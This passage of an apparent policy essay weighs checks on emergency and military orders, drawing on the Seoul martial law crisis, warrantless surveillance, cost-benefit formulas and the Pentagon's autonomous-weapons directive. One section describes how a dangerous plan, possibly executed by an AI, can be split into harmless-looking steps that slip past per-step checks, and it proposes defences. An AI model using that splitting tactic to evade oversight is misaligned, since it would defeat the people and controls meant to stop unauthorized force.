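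The president also had time to ask for a new law. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks. The secret programme ran for more than five years before a court took over its supervision in January 2007, and the president renewed it about 40 times, roughly every 45 days. The need to act within minutes may justify the first interception, but it can't justify renewing the programme for years without new legislation. Officials said that a public debate would have revealed the programme to terrorists, but this is a reason for secrecy rather than speed.

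Congress required the inspectors general of five agencies to review the programme, and they reported in July 2009 (Intelligence Community Inspectors General, 2009). According to the New York Times summary that Pelosi's office quoted in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), they found that the programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear.

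Congress later gave the administration part of what it wanted. Since 2008, the court has approved yearly rules for surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad, instead of issuing an order for each target. That suggests the old procedure was poorly suited to this surveillance, and that a faster lawful one was possible.

### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

In South Korea, the person claiming an emergency was the president, and delay protected the legislature. Some of the times below are approximate.

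| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:17 | President Yoon meets some of his ministers for about five minutes |
| 22:27 | He declares martial law on television |
| 22:46 | Colonel Kim first refuses to let the helicopters into Seoul's airspace |
| 22:48 | Police block the gates of the National Assembly |
| 23:06 | Police let members in again |
| 23:11 | The helicopters get clearance |
| 23:25 | The martial law command announces a ban on all political activity, including the Assembly's |
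| 23:37 | Police close the gates again, and some members climb over the fence |
| 23:48 | The first helicopters land at the Assembly |
| 00:34 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 00:47 | The speaker opens the session |
| 01:02 | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law |
| 04:27 | Yoon announces that he will comply |

The soldiers were in the building for 28 minutes before the vote. If Colonel Kim had not delayed the helicopters by 12 to 25 minutes, and the soldiers had moved at the same pace, they would have had 40 to 53 minutes. That might have been enough to prevent the vote, which needed 151 members.

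Other people slowed the operation too. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned at about 00:30, said the Assembly did not yet have a quorum, and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Staff blocked the Assembly's corridors with furniture, and crowds outside got in the soldiers' way.

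Yoon had no urgent reason to act that night. He complained that the opposition had impeached officials and was cutting the budget, but those disputes had been going on for months. Kwak also testified that on 1 December the defence minister had named the places to seize. That left two days to consult the cabinet, but the consultation lasted five minutes.

On 4 April 2025, all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove Yoon. They found that there had been no emergency as the constitution requires and that the five-minute meeting was not a genuine cabinet review. Yoon argued that he had only meant to give a warning, but the judges rejected this because he had sent troops to obstruct the Assembly. They attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. In February 2026, a court sentenced him to life in prison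 for insurrection.

The delay helped because it gave the Assembly time to act. If North Korean troops had been landing in Seoul, the same 25 minutes could have led to many deaths. Colonel Kim's question would still have been sensible, but somebody could have answered it immediately.

An American officer in his place would be in an uncertain legal position. In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, points out that American courts almost never examine a president's claim that conditions justify using troops at home. He quotes an 1827 Supreme Court ruling that subordinate officers have no right to review the president's decision. He proposes a narrow law to protect senior officers who refuse orders in extreme cases.

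### Deference or drills

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend broad executive power in emergencies. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade some liberty for security, and that the right balance shifts when a threat grows. They say judges should defer to the executive because it has better information than courts and legislatures, acts faster and can keep secrets. They accept that officials will make mistakes, but argue that judges do too, and that judicial review adds delay. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than legal rules do.

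Stephen Holmes, another law professor, disputes the idea that rules slow people down in emergencies. His main example, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), is a hospital emergency room. Staff follow strict protocols, such as double-checking a patient's blood type before a transfusion, because people under pressure forget obvious things. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, makes a similar case in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). Someone trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation can act at once because others worked out the steps beforehand. She argues that leaders use emergencies to persuade citizens to stop thinking, and that procedures practised in advance let citizens keep thinking.

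Posner and Vermeule can reply that hospitals see thousands of similar patients, while each national emergency is different, so old rules may fit badly. This is a good argument about what a government should do in a crisis, but it is weaker on who may order it. Nobody could have predicted the details of the 2001 attacks, but Congress could easily foresee that the FBI might someday need phone records urgently. It had created a procedure for that, which the FBI failed to train its staff to use.

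Holmes's analogy also has a gap, because the nurses check each other and no outsider reviews their work. His argument therefore supports quick, practised checks inside the executive more than review by courts. Such checks would probably have stopped many of the exigent letters, but a president can order his own officials to drop the checks.

Posner and Vermeule's argument is weakest when the executive invents the emergency. Secrecy and speed then help the executive abuse its power, and voters can't restrain a leader who has closed parliament. Crowds and reluctant soldiers did much to stop Yoon, which fits Posner and Vermeule's view that politics matters more than law. But law also mattered, because the members of parliament who climbed the fence were going to cast a vote that the constitution made binding, which gave the soldiers a reason to leave.

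### How many claims of urgency are true

Even if most officials are honest, most claims of urgency can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of orders are truly urgent, and that officials claim urgency for all of these and falsely claim it for 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 orders, they would make 200 true claims and 490 false ones (5% of 9,800), so only 29% of claims (200/690) would be true.

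The false claims outnumber the true ones because there are so many ordinary orders. The share of ordinary orders that claim urgency would also probably rise above 5% if false claims succeeded, as colleagues noticed that the exception was faster. If it reached half, only 4% of claims would be true.

More orders are truly urgent in a war, but many claims of urgency can still be false. If the task force had claimed self-defence for 80% of its strikes in Syria, and a quarter of all its strikes had been genuine self-defence, about 31% of the claims would have been true.

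Even an imperfect test of each claim of urgency can help a lot. Suppose 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass. In the first example, 180 true claims and 98 false ones get through, so 65% of the accepted claims are true. A second, independent test of the same quality raises that to 89%, but 38 of the 200 truly urgent orders then fail at least one test. An order that fails a test should therefore go to an approver on duty, with a short time limit, instead of being blocked.

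### Signs that a system could test

Software can't easily judge whether an emergency is real, but it can test several things that usually go with one.

| Sign of a doubtful claim | How to test it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| An approver was reachable | Message every approver when someone claims urgency, and log the replies | The FBI's attorneys were available, but nobody asked them |
| The threat was far away | Compare the positions of the target and friendly troops | Strikes miles from the front in Syria |
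| Other evidence contradicts the claim | Search for a second sensor covering the same place | The better drone at Baghuz |
| The claim came after the action | Compare timestamps | Exigent letters signed after the records arrived |
| Preparations began days earlier | Search for earlier orders to the same units | Kwak's list of places to seize |
| One unit claims urgency unusually often | Compare it with units doing similar work | The 80% share in Syria |
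| The promised paperwork never arrives | Suspend the exception until it does | The FBI's backlog |

The first test is probably the most useful because it takes little effort and, if an approver answers within a minute, the official no longer needs the exception. If nobody answers, the system should find out why, since the silence may be deliberate.

Tests work best when they use data that the requester doesn't control. Air Force lawyers compared the task force's self-defence justifications with drone footage, and suspected it of adding details, such as a man with a gun, that the video did not show. An AI that read only the written justifications would have approved those strikes. With access to the footage, it could have made the same comparison before each strike, although poor video might also fail to show a real gunman.

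A high rate of urgency claims is weaker evidence of abuse, because a unit in heavy fighting will have more emergencies. It justifies examining the unit's claims but not rejecting them automatically.

None of these tests would have caught the surveillance programme, because the president had approved it as a whole and officials didn't need to claim an emergency for each call. The warning sign was its repeated renewal. A system could, for example, allow an emergency measure to be renewed once and then require ordinary approval. Under that rule, the programme would have needed approval from a court or Congress after about 90 days.

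## Matching the check to the stakes

A government can't have a judge review every order, but it shouldn't send armed drones into a parliament on a signature alone. It has to decide which orders need a slow check, which need a fast one and which need none.

### When a check is worth its cost

The decision depends on six quantities. The values below are assumptions for illustration, with harm and value measured in the same unit.

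| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an order is unauthorized | 0.001 |
| f | Chance that the check catches an unauthorized order | 0.9 |
| H | Harm done by an unauthorized order | 10,000 |
| V | Value of a proper order carried out on time | 100 |
| d | Share of V lost to delay | 0.02 or 0.5 |
| r | Chance that a false refusal or an outage blocks a proper order | 0.01 |

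The check catches an unauthorized order with probability p × f, so it prevents an average harm of pfH per order. Its cost falls on proper orders, which make up 1 − p of the total. A proper order gets through with probability 1 − r and is then worth (1 − d)V, so the check preserves (1 − d)(1 − r) of its value on average and destroys the rest. The check is worth having if

pfH > (1 − p)V[1 − (1 − d)(1 − r)].

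With these figures the left side is 9. If delay reduces an order's value by 2%, the right side is about 3 and the check is worth running. If delay reduces the value by half, the right side is about 50 and the check does far more harm than good. The break-even point is a loss of about 8%. The earlier rule for choosing between failing open and failing closed is a special case, in which the check catches every improper order and destroys the whole value of a proper one.

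The formula treats delay only as a harm, so it undervalues checks that help by causing delay. Colonel Kim's check in Seoul helped only in this way.

The value of p also depends on whether anyone is checking. Suppose p is 0.001 with the check in place but would rise to 0.01 once people knew it was gone. With the check, the unauthorized orders it misses cause an average harm of 1 per order. Without it, the average would be 100. That increase of 99 is larger than the loss of about 50 that the check causes when delay destroys half the value of proper orders, so even the slow check is now worth keeping. The tenfold rise is a guess, but the FBI's exigent letters and the self-defence strikes in Syria suggest that people readily use a route that nobody watches. An official who wants to scrap a check because it rarely catches anything is relying on the value of p with the check in place, which may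 be higher once the check is gone.

### The three cases

The next table applies the rule to the three running cases, with V = 100 and f = 0.9 in all three. The other figures are again assumptions, though some of the delays come from earlier calculations.

| Case and check | p | H | d | r | Harm prevented | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile: an officer approves each shot | 0.001 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 35 |
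| Missile: the battery verifies a signed mandate | 0.001 | 10 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Intruder: any two of five officials approve | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 9 | 25 |
| Intruder: any two of nine officials approve | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 9 | 5 |
| Drones in a city: cabinet and lawyer approve | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 900 | 13 |

If response times follow the exponential pattern used earlier, a missile defence officer who takes 14 seconds on average would miss the 15-second limit about a third of the time. An unauthorized shot would have to be almost 400 times as harmful as losing the city to justify waiting for the officer's approval.

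Even the fast check has to be extremely reliable. A check over a network with 99.9% availability would lose 0.1 per order, about 11 times what it saves. A signature that the battery verifies on its own, and that fails once in 100,000 shots, loses less than it saves. This is a good reason to give the battery its permission in advance. The battery still needs to check signatures, because an enemy would soon start sending orders to a battery that accepted unsigned ones, and p would rise above 0.001.

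In the network intruder case, whether to require approval first depends on how many officials are on call. With five, approval comes too late so often that the defenders should disconnect the servers first and ask afterwards. With nine, the check is worth requiring. The larger group is easier to corrupt, but f could fall to about 0.5 before the check stopped being worthwhile. If the servers belonged to the election commission and H were 10,000, the check would be worth requiring with either group.

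The drones are the clearest case. Proper orders of this kind are rare, so p is high, and there are hours to spare, so d is low. The check is worth making as long as the harm from an unauthorized order is at least one and a half times the value of a proper one.

Nobody can measure the harm of a coup, but any plausible estimate gives the same answer in the first and last cases. The intruder case is closer, so a government should focus its estimates there.

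### Tiers in place of calculations

An officer can't estimate six quantities in the middle of an operation, so organizations sort actions into risk tiers beforehand and apply the same check to everything in a tier. Emil Michael's plan for levels of autonomy that depend on risk is an example.

Tiers can greatly reduce the number of false refusals. In the earlier illustration, a check with four questions blocked about 390 of 10,000 proper orders a week. If only the ten most dangerous orders each week faced all four questions, the check would block about 20 proper orders a year. But it can't catch an unauthorized order that someone has put in a lower tier. If one in five unauthorized orders is misplaced this way, f falls from 0.9 to 0.72.

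Air forces have used expected civilian deaths to set tiers of approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all, the New York Times reported that July. Commanders may have sent him only strikes with a very strong case, in which case the threshold worked by discouraging the others, or his approval may have been a formality. With no refusals in 50 cases, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

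This kind of threshold is simple to apply, and it sends the deadliest decisions to someone who answers to the president. Its weakness is that the staff planning the strike usually produce the estimate too. If they expect 31 deaths, they can change the time of day or use a smaller bomb, which is the purpose of the rule. But they can also get the estimate down to 29 by changing an assumption.

### The Pentagon's senior review

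The Pentagon's main approval tier for autonomous weapons applies to types of weapon instead of individual orders. Under U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

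Reviewers have to verify, among other things, that the weapon lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that it finishes an attack within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. A weapon also needs a new review if its software, mission, targets or surroundings change enough that the old approval no longer covers it.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

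- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against objects in very fast or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

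Officials have to document the decision that a weapon qualifies for an exemption before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles.

These rules mostly fit the formula. They require extra work for weapons that could kill people without an operator choosing the target, and the review adds nothing to d in combat because it takes place years before a battle. An interceptor in orbit that protects a whole country would probably need the review, since the exemption covers only the local defence of bases and crewed platforms. However, the review would not use up any of the interceptor's 90 seconds.

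It is unclear how often the review happens. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and dangerous enough to need the review, or any that were had received waivers. The Pentagon has since said little about how it applies the review to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop. If no weapon has ever gone through it, the requirement may have persuaded designers to keep humans in control, or it may have had no effect.

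### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it, since it restricts access to several other directives.

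The White House memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests the president wants a lighter review. It also asks for an update that ensures the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* treated this request as a chance to build human control into the weapons themselves. The president's wording would also fit a requirement that weapons verify their orders, or one that they simply obey him.

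CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to hundreds of drones. Officials tend to apply the term only to the drone or missile, but such software can also select and attack targets. If the directive covered only the drones, each might qualify as semi-autonomous because it is given its target, and nobody would review the software that picks the targets.

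Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review process statutory, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, and would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Its text is not hostile to the technology, and largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democratic senators that lists "maximizing autonomy" among its purposes. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails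 on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits.

A statute would be much harder to loosen than the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite without approval from outside the executive branch. But putting the tier in statute might not improve the review, because the office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Risk that changes with circumstances

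Fixed tiers can't respond to new information, such as an outage that makes a coup more likely. Computer scientists have proposed risk-adaptive access control, which calculates the risk of each request and adjusts the check to match.

The best-known model is Fuzzy MLS, which Pau-Chen Cheng and colleagues, mostly at IBM, published in 2007. MLS stands for multi-level security, the traditional system in which a person with secret clearance can read secret documents but not top secret ones. Fuzzy MLS replaces this yes-or-no rule with a risk estimate, calculated by multiplying the chance that a reader will leak a document by the damage the leak would do. The chance rises along an S-shaped curve as the document's sensitivity increases relative to the reader's clearance. The system grants access if the risk is below a soft boundary and refuses it if the risk is above a hard boundary. Between the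 two, it grants access with precautions, such as closer auditing or deducting the risk from the reader's limited allowance.

The same method could work for orders. Suppose a system lets an order through without a check if its expected harm, p × H, is below 1, requires a quick check from 1 to 100, and a quorum above 100. With the figures at the start of this section, the expected harm is 10, so the order needs only a quick check. Now suppose the phone network fails. If accidents cause such failures 0.1% of the time and usurpers always cause one, p rises to about 50% and the expected harm to 5,000, so the same order now needs a quorum.

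This only works if the quorum is still reachable, for example over a separate network. The formula also needs good estimates of p, and there have been very few coups to calculate them from. Cheng and colleagues presented their model as an experiment and had to choose the shape of the curve by judgement. A wrong estimate can also seem more scientific when it comes from a formula than when it is a colonel's guess.

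Robert McGraw of the National Security Agency described a related design in 2009, in which a strong enough operational need can outweigh the risk. This is sensible because the calculation should include V as well as H. But V and d usually come from the person who wants to act, who has an incentive to call the mission vital and the deadline short. Someone else should set standard values of V and d for each type of mission, and the requester should have to explain any departure from them.

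### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

Both fixed and adaptive tiers can miss a dangerous plan split into steps that each look safe, which is the problem Burak Oktenli raised. He adds in his Modern War Institute article that an AI can string together hundreds of such small decisions a minute.

Applying the break-even rule to each step separately gives the wrong answer. Suppose a usurper divides a plan with an H of 10,000 into 100 steps, each of which seems able to cause a harm of only 100. The left side of the formula is then 0.09 for each step, so no step seems worth checking at a cost of 3. Yet a single check of the whole plan would prevent an expected harm of 9 for the same cost. In Seoul, the police closed some gates, an air control desk cleared a flight, and soldiers set out to secure a server room, all of which officials do on ordinary days.

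Banks have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large deposits into small ones. The rules therefore require banks to add up a customer's transactions over a day, and Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. A military system could keep a running total of risk. If each unit had a daily risk allowance of 50, it could take 500 steps with a risk of 0.1 each before it needed approval. The system should also keep a total for each target, because a usurper could spread the steps over many units.

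Adding up the risks of individual actions doesn't work when the danger comes from their combination. Moving troops near parliament, restricting phone calls, closing broadcasters and detaining politicians are far more alarming together than separately. A system could require a quorum whenever three of these four happen on the same day. If each happened independently on 1% of days, three would coincide about once in 700 years. They aren't independent, since a terrorist attack might lead to several of them, but a check on the next step would be reasonable even then.

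Detecting such a pattern would require watching the army, the police and the telephone companies at once. Whoever ran the monitoring system would have a very useful tool for a coup, so no single ministry should control it. Where possible, it is probably better for people to approve whole plans than individual commands, since programmers reviewed plans much more carefully. The approval should cover only the steps listed in the plan, and an AI would have to ask again before adding one.

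### Tiers under pressure

An organization under pressure may change its tiers instead of following them. The task force in Syria moved most of its strikes into the looser category of self-defence. Israel changed the threshold itself. Hours after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, its military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, the New York Times reported in December 2024. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

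Raising a threshold openly can be legitimate, because acting quickly may have become more valuable. In the formula, though, a higher V justifies a faster check and doesn't make the deaths any less harmful. Setting new limits on the worst day of a war is also risky, because the people setting them are frightened and angry. A government could write wartime tiers in advance and require the legislature to renew them after a few weeks.

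Relabelling is harder to notice. Under Directive 3000.09, an "operator-supervised" weapon is one whose operator can step in before it does unacceptable damage. An operator with a stop button can't do that if a swarm finishes its attack in three seconds, but an official in a hurry might accept the label. The directive's working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior review, but it does so at the request of the service developing the weapon. It would be safer if the group examined every claimed exemption, or at least a random sample.

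### Political danger

Nearly all of these tiers measure danger by how many people an action could kill or how much damage it could do, but a seizure of power may kill nobody. Soldiers can take over an election commission's servers without firing a shot. A jammer that blocks phone signals in a parliament could qualify for the directive's exemption for non-lethal force against objects, and the directive would not cover a software attack on the same phones.

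The directive does address misuse, but mainly by outsiders. It repeatedly requires designers to guard against interference by "unauthorized parties", which is a matter of authentication. It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Under that definition, a drone attack on legislators would not be an unintended engagement if the commander meant to target them. Lawyers must review each weapon for consistency with domestic law, and people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the directive does not require the weapon to check whether a particular order is lawful.

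Critics of the Pentagon tend to share this focus on physical harm. In his letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the revision, Senator Gallego (2026) asked six questions about friendly fire, civilians in host countries, and enemies who might trigger an accident so that an ally closes its bases to American forces. He did not ask what would stop a president from using the weapons against Americans. The Arms Control Association found that the Senate committee's draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than bills by other Democratic senators.

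A better set of tiers would rate each action separately for political danger.

| | Low political danger | High political danger |
|---|---|---|
| Low physical danger | Delivering fuel, moving a camera drone: log it | Disconnecting election servers, jamming phones at parliament: approval from several institutions |
| High physical danger | Shooting down a missile: signed mandate | Armed drones in the country's own cities: approval from several institutions, and refusal if the check fails |

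Political danger is harder to rate than physical danger, but a few signs are easy to test, such as whether the action affects a parliament, a court, an election body, a broadcaster or an opposition party, and how much force a single person would control. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth is creating a command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. The command's approved mission is mostly to build and supply drones, so it may never direct them in battle. If it did, an order from its commander would deserve a stricter check than the same order from a captain with ten drones.

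### Force at home

Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for using autonomous weapons inside the United States. A drone that the Pentagon had approved for a foreign desert might need a new review before patrolling an American city, because its surroundings would be very different. But the same officials, all of whom work for the president, would carry out that review.

The Pentagon treats domestic operations separately, in a 2010 directive on military support for civilian authorities (Directive 3025.18). The directive does not authorize armed drones for such missions. This is close to the flat ban that Forethought suggested, and it shows that a military can operate under one. But the Pentagon wrote the rule for itself and could withdraw it.

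The case for giving domestic force its own tier is strong. Legitimate orders of this kind are rare, a wrong one could end a democracy, and the government usually has hours to decide and human troops it can send instead. A country that issued ten such orders in a decade could spend a full day checking each one with little disruption. A weapon's software can also check most of the rule by comparing locations with a map.

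Location alone would be a poor test, however. Military bases in the United States report hundreds of drone incidents a year, and an interceptor may have to destroy a missile above the capital. The tier should therefore cover force against people but not force against uncrewed objects. It should also cover non-violent action against institutions that could remove a leader, such as disconnecting an election commission's servers.

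A president could still evade a separate tier by describing protesters as foreign fighters, or by relying on police forces and private companies that the rule doesn't cover. The definition should therefore depend on where the people are rather than on what the government calls them, and it should apply to every armed body the state controls or pays. The most serious objection is that a real insurrection might overwhelm the police and the army while the approvers were still trying to meet. Governments have very rarely lost control of a country because they lacked armed drones, and a spare set of approvers in another city would reduce the danger further. If one order in ten were unauthorized and the check stopped 90% of those, it would be worth having even if it also blocked every proper order, provided that an unauthorized order did more than ten times as much harm as a proper one did good.
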